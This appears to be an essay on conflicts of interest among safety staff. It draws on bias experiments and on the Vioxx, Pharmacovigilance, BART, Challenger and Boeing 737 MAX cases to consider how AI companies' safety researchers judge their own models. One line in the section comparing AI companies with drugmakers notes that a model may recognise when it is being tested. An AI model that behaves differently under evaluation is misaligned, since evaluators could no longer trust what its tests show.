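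Spamann's students had no financial stake in either side. Before they made their predictions, he reminded some of them that he wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". He detected no benefit from the reminder, but his sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one. He also notes that a 30-point gap is compatible with 70% of the students being unbiased. Averages like these do not show that everyone is slightly biased, and some members of a safety team may be hardly biased at all.

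Safety researchers, unlike lawyers, are supposed to find out what is true rather than argue for a side. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, tested a role closer to theirs, that of an auditor. Participants valued a company that was for sale, some as the buyer's auditor and some as the seller's. An auditor should reach the same value whoever the client is, but the participants' valuations favoured their clients. Their private judgements did too, even when they could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that they believed what they had reported.

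People who briefly play auditors in an experiment are not professionals with a reputation to protect, but experience does not seem to remove the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving judgements of fairness. The negotiators could not be randomly assigned to sides, and some may have been posturing.

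### A researcher who assesses her employer's model

A safety researcher is like the participants who learned their side first, because she joins the company before she reads the test results. This may not matter if the results are clear. But when she has to choose between calling a danger "unlikely" and "very unlikely", as Anthropic's staff did, she can favour the company without noticing, even if she feels no pressure to do so. She may see a model's odd behaviour in a transcript as a quirk of the test, while an outside evaluator sees it as a warning.

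Selling her shares would not entirely solve this problem, because Spamann's students leaned towards their side even though they held no shares. Telling her to be objective may not help much either.

No one knows how large the effect would be in a real safety team. The participants worked with strangers on one case, usually for an hour or two, for course credit or a few dollars, and none of them risked their career. A safety researcher has years to grow attached to her colleagues and far more to lose from an unwelcome verdict. But she also has more expertise, colleagues who check her work, and a strong reason to get the answer right if she thinks a mistake could kill people. More time in a role doesn't necessarily increase bias either, since Spamann's first group had their roles for five days and showed about the same gap as the students who got theirs in class.

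Some remedies for bias work better than a reminder that it exists. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated the motorcycle case, and half of the pairs first wrote down the weaknesses in their own side. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. However, the instructions told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may have adjusted their predictions because of the hint. In earlier work, the same researchers found that informing people about the bias did nothing. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

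Before agreeing on a risk rating, a safety team could ask each member to write down the best evidence that the proposed rating is too low. It could also have staff grade transcripts without knowing which company's model produced them, much like the participants who read first and learned their side later. Blind grading would work less well for researchers who can recognise their own model from its style.

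Disclosure is a more familiar remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on the estimator's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know this, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest made some allowance for it, but not enough, and ended up worse off than those who had not been told. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure to offset the scepticism they expected, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

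If a safety report discloses that its writers own shares in the company, readers may therefore still be no better informed about how far to adjust its conclusions. The comparison is loose, because the advisers were anonymous, while a safety researcher's peers will remember a misleading report. Disclosure also works better when people can avoid the conflict. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers often avoided conflicts of interest they would have to disclose.

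### Bias towards the safety community

Attachment to the safety community can cause the same bias. A researcher whose friends and former colleagues think her company is reckless may read an ambiguous transcript as more alarming than it is. She might want their respect or a future job at an evaluator, but the bias can arise without either motive. Babcock and colleagues describe a classic study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students, who were not paid to favour either side, watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, the opposing university's students counted more fouls than its own students did.

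Outside evaluators can have this bias even if they take no money from the company, because many belong to the same community and may see themselves as a check on the companies. When a company's staff rate a danger lower than an evaluator does, the gap alone does not show who is mistaken. Spamann similarly notes that the difference between the two sides of lawyers in his study proves at least one side was biased, but one could have been right, since the true chance of a government victory was unknown.

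None of these experiments tested people with ties to both sides. A researcher with such ties may feel pulled in both directions. The two biases might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong. She might also follow whichever group she spoke to last.

If missing a catastrophe is much worse than delaying a safe product, companies have a good reason to stop a release at a low probability of disaster, but not to welcome a bias towards alarm that inflates the probability. Suppose a company's executives will delay any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. If a researcher thinks the chance is 0.5% but reports 2% to be safe, the executives will delay a model that their own rule, which already allows for caution, would have let through. Once they suspect her of doing this, they may start to discount her figures, including those she has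 not inflated.

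## Drug-safety staff in pharmaceutical companies

Unlike the participants in the experiments, who were each given one side to take, a drug company's safety staff have two. They work for the company that sells the drug, and they carry out duties that the law imposes for the benefit of patients. Their position is much like that of a safety researcher at an AI company, except that the law specifies much of what they must report, to whom and by when. The best-documented test of how much this helps is the case of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The regulator had Merck's figures on heart attacks within months, but people argued about what the figures meant for another four years.

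### Two authorities over one employee

The industry calls this work pharmacovigilance. Staff collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients, clinical trials and medical journals. They assess whether each event was serious, whether the drug's label already mentions it, and whether the drug could have caused it. In the United States, the company has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about an event that is both serious and unexpected. European law sets the same deadline for serious suspected reactions.

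A drug company pays and promotes its safety staff, and can dismiss them. The regulator sets their deadlines, inspects their files and can penalise the company for what they leave out. If a safety officer receives a report that a patient died of unexpected liver failure, her manager may not lawfully tell her to hold it back until after a product launch. Her legal duty to report comes before her duty to her employer, whereas the researcher with the redacted log had no such rule.

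Much of the job still depends on judgement. Staff search the reports for patterns, often by comparing proportions. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is 4% ÷ 1% = 4. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2, based on three or more cases, is worth investigating. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug is to blame, because doctors report some reactions more readily than others. Staff have to decide whether the drug may be causing harm or the pattern only reflects how reactions are reported, and their employer would prefer the second conclusion.

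Berman (2021) points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that it is harder to tell when a drug has caused a common illness, such as a heart attack, than when it has caused one doctors seldom see.

### What Merck's scientists wrote about heart attacks

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause fatal stomach bleeding because the stomach needs COX-1. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. But COX-1 also helps blood clot, so the older drugs might give patients some protection against heart attacks that Vioxx would not.

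Merck's scientists were discussing the possible heart risks of Vioxx by November 1996, according to Gurkirpal Singh's testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given lectures sponsored by Merck, had received internal company documents from the committee. In e-mails from early 1997, scientists considered excluding people with weak hearts from a trial so that the difference in heart attacks would not be evident. One warned that if the trial excluded aspirin users, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". In 1998, a Merck scientist compared Vioxx patients with people who had taken no drug in the company's other studies, and found that serious heart problems were more than twice as common among the women on Vioxx. Singh was not aware that Merck had ever published this finding.

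The large trial, VIGOR, compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped, but the Vioxx group had far more heart attacks. On 9 March 2000, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues about the results. He said the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the problem was "mechanism-based", meaning it came from the way the drug works (California Healthline, *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*).

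Merck publicly said that naproxen had protected the patients who took it, and that Vioxx had not harmed the others (California Healthline, *Merck Considered Reformulation of Vioxx To Address Safety Risks*). Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) describes testimony that Scolnick had worried about the drug's safety years before the withdrawal but was also upset that the FDA wanted warnings on it.

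VIGOR could not show which explanation was right because it had no placebo group. Merck thought it unethical to leave people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain for so long. The full data show five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, so naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 1/5) to explain the whole difference. Aspirin, which affects clotting more completely and permanently, prevents perhaps a third. However, the trial recorded so few heart attacks that the true ratio could have been as low as 1.68, which would require naproxen to prevent only about 40%. The naproxen theory was doubtful but not absurd, and Merck's scientists had thought of something like it before they had a bad result to explain.

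This explanation was also the more convenient of two readings of the same data. Spamann's law students favoured their own side after half an hour of reading. Merck's scientists had spent years on Vioxx, so the convenient explanation could have prevailed among them without anyone lying.

The published article made the heart-attack risk of Vioxx hard to see. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which is the usual direction, but gave the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx. It described heart attacks as "less common in the naproxen group", with a relative risk of 0.2, so readers had to work out for themselves that the risk was five times as high on Vioxx. Berman can find no reasonable explanation for the switch.

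In the full figures, heart attacks occurred at a rate of about 7.4 per 1,000 patients a year on Vioxx and 1.5 on naproxen. Only people with the trial data could see this pattern. Even if Vioxx caused the whole difference, a doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would see one extra heart attack roughly every three years, and would have no particular reason to suspect the drug.

### The withdrawal and Merck's defence

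Merck gave the FDA its findings in June 2000, and an advisory committee discussed them publicly the following February. The label did not mention them until April 2002, when they appeared under "Precautions" rather than in the more prominent "Warnings" section. Until the law changed in 2007, the FDA had to negotiate such wording with the company.

Another trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in people at risk of colon polyps. On 24 September 2004, Merck's laboratory head told the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September.

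Gilmartin defended the company before the Senate Finance Committee that November. He said Merck had announced the VIGOR results promptly and sent them to the FDA. It had then checked two trials in which patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems took either Vioxx or a placebo, and found no difference in cardiovascular events. He said no controlled trial before APPROVe had shown Vioxx to be worse than a placebo, and Merck could have kept selling it with a new label. He added that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it.

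Merck's board commissioned an inquiry into the company's handling of Vioxx, led by former judge John Martin of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. After 20 months, it found no basis for the claim that senior officials had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. But it criticised the company's "poor judgment and errors", including statements that played down the risk, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks*. Merck paid for the inquiry, and a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation said that firms doing such work are "not paid to be impartial", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

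Scolnick's e-mail is strong evidence that he suspected the drug in March 2000, but it does not show that he still did after seeing the Alzheimer's trials. Scientists are supposed to change their minds when new data arrive. Merck's publicity is harder to defend. The trial could not distinguish a harmful drug from a protective one, so Merck would have been justified in telling doctors that nobody knew whether its drug was harmful. It instead advertised a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", a claim that the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in a September 2001 warning letter.

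### The three missing heart attacks

A second dispute concerned three heart attacks left out of the article, all in patients on Vioxx. In December 2005, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published VIGOR, announced that the data they received had not included them. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) gives the figures with and without the three heart attacks.

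| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

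The overall result changes little, and Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's academic investigators, called the two versions "essentially the same risk" in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). The editors were more concerned about the last two rows. The article had suggested that the danger was different for patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts, about 4% of the trial. All three missing heart attacks occurred among the other patients. Even with them included, the interval for this larger group just reaches 1, which would mean no difference, so the full data make it harder to reassure these patients but do not prove that Vioxx harmed them.

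The investigators replied that they had followed the rules. Merck had fixed a date after which the trial would stop counting cardiovascular events, and the three heart attacks came later. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, told the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (CMAJ, 2006) that the company had chosen the date before the events occurred. Changing such a rule after seeing the results would normally be bad practice. But the trial kept counting stomach problems after that date, for about two weeks according to Schnitzer and a month according to CMAJ. The journal's editors called this an "untenable feature of trial design" because it gave the drug's main benefit longer to show up than its main danger.

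A Merck memorandum of 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Schnitzer said that the investigators outside Merck learned of them only six months after publication. If both accounts are right, the authors who knew were Merck employees, and their academic co-authors signed the article without this information. The editors also found that someone had deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its submission. Schnitzer maintained that the deleted material was an empty table.

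He also asked, reasonably, why the journal had waited so long. The FDA had made the extra heart attacks public in February 2001, and the editors learned of them that year. The editors explained that, until they saw the memorandum, they had assumed the authors learned of the heart attacks too late to include them. Because the FDA published the data, outsiders could correct the figures whatever the authors had intended, though few doctors would have looked.

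Academic authors could have even less control than they had in VIGOR. Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of an article on another Vioxx trial, said Merck had "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and written the first draft. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him as saying he relied on the cardiovascular data the company gave him.

### Pressure on people outside the company

The FDA also had divided loyalties. David Graham worked in its Office of Drug Safety, which looked for dangers in drugs already on sale. It had to persuade the Office of New Drugs, which had approved those drugs, to act on them. Graham called this an inherent conflict of interest. He had studied Vioxx using a health insurer's records, and he testified to a committee that he softened his conclusions in 2004 because he thought the data would otherwise never "see the light of day". Sandra Kweder of the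 Office of New Drugs told the same committee that colleagues had raised scientific objections and Graham had revised the text voluntarily. Graham estimated from Merck's trials that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Safety staff who work for the regulator instead of the company evidently can still have managers with past decisions to defend.

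Companies have also put pressure on academics. When Singh kept asking Merck for the full VIGOR data, he was told that a senior vice-president could make life "very difficult" for him, and the executive complained to Singh's superiors at Stanford. A colleague wrote to Gilmartin, who put a stop to it, and Singh says Merck treated him well from then on. Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, found in a study funded by the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid that cheaper versions worked equally well. Her contract let the company veto publication, and she withdrew the article shortly before it was due to appear in 1995. It was published two years later. John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned in 1999 that the diabetes drug Avandia might harm the heart. Executives at its maker, SmithKline Beecham, complained to the head of his department,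 and a Senate inquiry later described their conduct as intimidation. Neither Dong nor Buse was a company employee, so a university post evidently gives limited protection when a company controls the contract or can influence the department head.

### Employees who reported fraud

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistle-blowers from 17 successful American cases. All had sued on the government's behalf and received a share of the money recovered. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of those 22 first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers told four of the insiders that the practice was legal, and told twelve to drop the matter and follow orders.

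Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from the company, including worse sales territories, offers of money, threats and dismissal. At least eight suffered severe financial damage. One lost two houses, his cars and his retirement savings. Thirteen of the 26 interviewees had stress-related illnesses, and six reported divorce or other serious family trouble. The cases lasted 4.9 years on average. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry afterwards. The median payment was $3 million, but most thought it small for what they had been through. Twenty-two of the 26 interviewees still believed they had done something important.

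Sixteen of the 22 insiders noticed the fraud after joining the company or being promoted. People who have done a job for years may stop seeing what is odd about it. If so, AI companies would have a reason to hire safety researchers from outside and ask them early on what surprises them.

Most of these people sold drugs, and most of the cases concerned inflated prices or illegal marketing. Merck's settlement in the sample involved Vioxx, but it concerned unpaid rebates and payments to doctors rather than heart attacks. Kesselheim and colleagues included only cases that the government took up and won, so the payments are larger than a typical whistleblower could expect. Like other studies of people who went public, theirs misses complaints that succeeded without publicity.

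Dinesh Thakur's work was closer to a safety researcher's. In 2004, his manager at the Indian drug-maker Ranbaxy asked him to check the data the company had given regulators around the world, and his team found that much of it was invented. The manager took the findings to a committee of the board and later resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name. The FDA inspected a factory in 2006 but did not bar imports of some 30 of the company's drugs until 2008. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, the company paid $500 million in all, and Thakur received about $48 million. This is a single case, and the reward was unusually large, but Thakur's conflict with Ranbaxy began with what he found while doing the work it had assigned him.

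### The EU's qualified person

European law tries not to let drug safety depend on an individual's courage. Every company that sells medicines in the EU must name a Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for the company's safety system. Regulators must be able to reach this person at any hour. A 2012 regulation requires the company to give them enough authority to influence how it monitors safety. If they are not a doctor, they must have a doctor's help. Under official guidance, the company should tell regulators about an urgent new danger within three working days.

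If these rules had governed Merck in March 2000, the qualified person would have had a strong case for reporting Scolnick's suspicion along with the figures, because it concerned the balance of the drug's risks and benefits. Regulators would also have known whom to ask. But the qualified person is still a company employee, not a government inspector, and the company chooses her, pays her and can replace her. Unlike Boeing's delegated certification staff, she does not make decisions on the regulator's behalf.

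There is little evidence on whether the role works. European law already required a weaker version of it in the 1990s, so Merck should have had such a person throughout the years it sold Vioxx in Europe, yet the drug stayed on the market. Roche had a qualified person, but in 2012 British inspectors discovered that the company had never assessed about 80,000 reports from an American programme for patients, including some 15,000 deaths, to see whether its drugs might be responsible. The European Medicines Agency later found no new danger in the reports, and the European Commission closed the case in 2017 without a fine.

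These failures don't show that the role is useless, because a qualified person who persuades her company to report a danger early leaves nothing for journalists or courts to find. The requirement also applies to every company in the market, so it is difficult to compare companies with and without such a person. One can say only that the role seems to make it easier to trace a company's silence to someone, and that it depends on regulators carrying out inspections.

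### How AI companies differ

Merck's VIGOR trial assigned patients to drugs at random and counted the same event in both groups, so critics could redo the arithmetic years later. AI safety researchers rarely have such data. The catastrophe they worry about most has not happened, and "very unlikely" in Anthropic's risk report is a judgement that critics cannot check against a count of events. In other ways their evidence is better. They can run the same model through a test thousands of times in a day and read its reasoning, whereas Merck needed thousands of patients and many months. Unlike a drug, however, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

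Drug companies must report a serious unexpected event even while its cause is in doubt. AI companies' reporting duties are newer and have a higher threshold. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. The message board that a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 might not have qualified under either law because nobody yet knew it would matter, although a drug-safety officer with a comparable suspicion about a patient's death would have had to report it.

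The FDA must approve a drug before a company can sell it, and can later withdraw that approval. Merck took Vioxx off the market voluntarily, but knew that the FDA would see the same data. The FDA's power helps a drug company's safety staff, because executives who ignore a warning have to consider what the agency will do. In the EU, the AI Act allows the European Commission to order a general-purpose AI model off the market, but no American statute requires an AI company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A safety researcher at an American AI company who loses an internal argument therefore has less outside authority to back her than drug-safety staff have.

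Many drug-safety staff are doctors or pharmacists, with a licence and a professional code. But pharmacovigilance itself is not a licensed profession, and the qualified person's powers come from a law that defines the post and its duties. Parliaments could create a similar post in AI companies without first licensing AI safety as a profession. They would have to define what the holder must report, which is easier for drugs because regulators have long agreed that a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect counts as serious. Without a comparable list for AI, the holder could report directly to the regulator but would still have to decide for herself when to do so against her employer's wishes.

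## Safety engineers at BART, Morton Thiokol and Boeing

Engineers had to decide when to go against an employer long before AI researchers did, and three American cases are unusually well documented. In 1972, BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new railway, fired three engineers who had taken their doubts about its automatic trains to a board member. In 1986, managers at the rocket-maker Morton Thiokol overruled engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after Boeing employees had approved much of the model's design on the government's behalf.

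### Three engineers and a board member

BART planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. A consortium of engineering firms directed construction, and Westinghouse had a $26 million contract for the control system. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer who had spent ten months with the Westinghouse team, came to believe that nobody was supervising its work properly. Hjortsvang wrote five memos to his superiors, the earliest in April 1969 (Unger, 1973, *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*). In one, he predicted that once the system was fully running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. His managers did little in response. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, got vague answers and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought the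 testing was unprofessional and the announced opening dates unrealistic.

Late in 1971, the three approached Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors, who gave a report to the board and top managers and then told the press. According to the journalist Gordon Friedlander, Hjortsvang had thought publicity was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals. In February 1972, the board heard a consultant present the criticisms and the contractors respond, then voted ten to two to back management. Managers then worked out who had gone to Helix and told the three to resign or be fired. When they refused, BART dismissed them without written reasons, whereas OpenAI gave at least a general reason for dismissing its three researchers in 2026. Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

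The engineers had bypassed their managers, but they had gone to Helix, a member of BART's governing body, so it is hard to call this a leak. However, they could not control what he did with the information.

BART opened its first stretch of line on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later, the automatic control failed on a train approaching Fremont, and the train ran past the end of the station, injuring several passengers. The accident matched the engineers' concerns only loosely, since Hjortsvang had predicted failures that would stop trains, though Unger calls it a dramatic confirmation. Separate investigations by the state legislature and a panel of distinguished engineers gave the three engineers better support, broadly agreeing with them. Their warnings had led to the legislature's report, but it did not mention them.

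The engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief that took no position on the facts. The brief asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so that an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000. The engineers were short of money and unsure of winning, partly because they had falsely told their managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. They accepted, so the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument.

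The engineers' lie is understandable, since they expected to lose their jobs if they told the truth, but it gave BART a complaint against them unrelated to the trains. Unger clearly sympathises with the engineers. In his later encyclopedia article, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, he notes that *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book on the case, mainly gives management's view.

### The night before the Challenger launch

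Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and opened a small gap, which the rings had to fill before hot gas escaped. If the first ring failed within about 170 milliseconds of ignition, the second would probably still seal the joint, but it was less likely to do so after that. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

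The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, since December 1982, NASA had classed this joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After further damage to the rings in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials in charge of Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

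On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol estimated that the O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest previous flight, a year earlier. On that flight, soot had got past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that it might ground the shuttle until April.

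Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. When a NASA manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had felt "badly defeated", but that managers had a right to decide after hearing from their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

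Lund had two roles, and Mason's remark told him which should take priority. Lund gave the commission a different explanation. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Such a reversal can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same. If a joint has a one-in-ten chance of failing, nobody can prove that it will fail or that it will hold, so the launch goes ahead if the objectors must prove their case and waits if the supporters must. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model unless its safety team shows it to be dangerous will release some models that a company requiring evidence of safety would hold back.

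### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also blamed a NASA structure that let safety problems bypass top officials. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reported that Marshall's leaders still defended the process after testifying.

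The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the story that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described what she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers found damage that the design had not allowed for, investigated it and judged the risk acceptable. They then treated similar damage as expected. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and seemed reasonable given the one before. On her account, Marshall's managers applied their usual standards of evidence on the night before the launch, and Thiokol's argument about temperature did not meet them.

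Much of the commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's account. Boisjoly's first chart that night was unchanged from an earlier presentation, and he said it set out "the rationale for why we were continuing to fly". Thiokol had certified the boosters on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. But gradual acceptance does not explain the private discussion very well. Boisjoly and Thompson saw that the forecast was far outside their experience and said so, so this particular risk had not become normal to them. Customer pressure and the reversed burden of proof better explain why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour, although Vaughan's account better explains how the shuttle came to be flying with a bad joint.

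The managers knew that the engineers objected, but there is no good evidence that the managers expected the crew to die. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed it.

The engineers may also have presented their case badly. They showed soot from the 53°F flight, but someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had soot too, which made temperature look irrelevant. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts the statistician Edward Tufte's criticism that the engineers should have shown results from all the flights.

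The undamaged flights matter a great deal. NASA had recovered boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of these had damaged O-rings in the joints. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

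or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 63°F dividing line comes from looking at the results. A fuller analysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

Boisjoly and three co-authors replied to Tufte in 2002 that his graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that he had misunderstood what the engineers knew and were arguing. The engineers also had only a few hours to prepare, and Boisjoly had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October. A better chart might have persuaded Hardy, but a company is relying heavily on luck if it will delay a launch only when engineers can produce a convincing statistical analysis in an afternoon.

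Boisjoly gave the commission his internal memos, including one from July 1985 in which he warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress and never returned to Thiokol, and a court dismissed his lawsuits against the company. In 1988, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award, and he lectured on engineering ethics until shortly before his death in 2012. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had also opposed the launch and testified about it. The company demoted him but reversed the demotion after members of Congress threatened its contracts, and he led the redesign of the joint. His case suggests that powerful outsiders can protect an employee if they act while he is still employed.

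### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its work to qualified employees of the manufacturers it regulates. Boeing called these employees authorised representatives while it was developing the 737 MAX. Unlike the EU's qualified persons for drug safety, they approved parts of the product on the regulator's behalf.

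Delegation makes sense because the FAA has limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 under this system. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) found that delegation on the MAX had gone too far. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

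The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In both crashes, it acted on false readings from a single sensor, and 346 people died. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that authorised representatives, who could approve designs for the FAA, had raised important problems inside Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule clearly required them to.

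In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the staff of its delegation programme, and more than 520 people responded. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. The main figures appear in the committee's report, a letter from its leaders DeFazio and Larsen, and Business Insider.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Had experienced what they considered undue pressure | 39% |
| Of those, had experienced it in more than one situation | 80% |
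| Worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% |
| Confident that they could address concerns about it | More than 80% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |

About 39% of respondents had met such pressure, and 80% of those, or about 31% of all respondents, had met it more than once. When lawmakers asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, he stressed that 97% knew how to report it. But employees who know how to report a manager can still be afraid to do so. Respondents blamed the pressure on workload, schedules and confusion from working as both company experts and FAA representatives.

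The survey covered staff on several airliners, as Bloomberg noted, and does not show how many of those under pressure worked on the MAX or whether the pressure changed any approvals. Still, the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

FAA staff had similar worries about their own agency. In a survey released in 2020, 56% of employees in its certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and affecting safety. A company's safety staff get less help from a regulator if the regulator's managers also want to please the company.

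### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, was a boundary spanner in an unusually powerful position. He told the FAA how the MAX differed from the previous 737, which the FAA used to decide how much training pilots needed. Boeing badly wanted to avoid training in flight simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably.

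Forkner, the chief technical pilot, shared Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training. The House committee found that he had talked an airline out of requiring it and boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". In 2016, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in developing training that needed no simulator.

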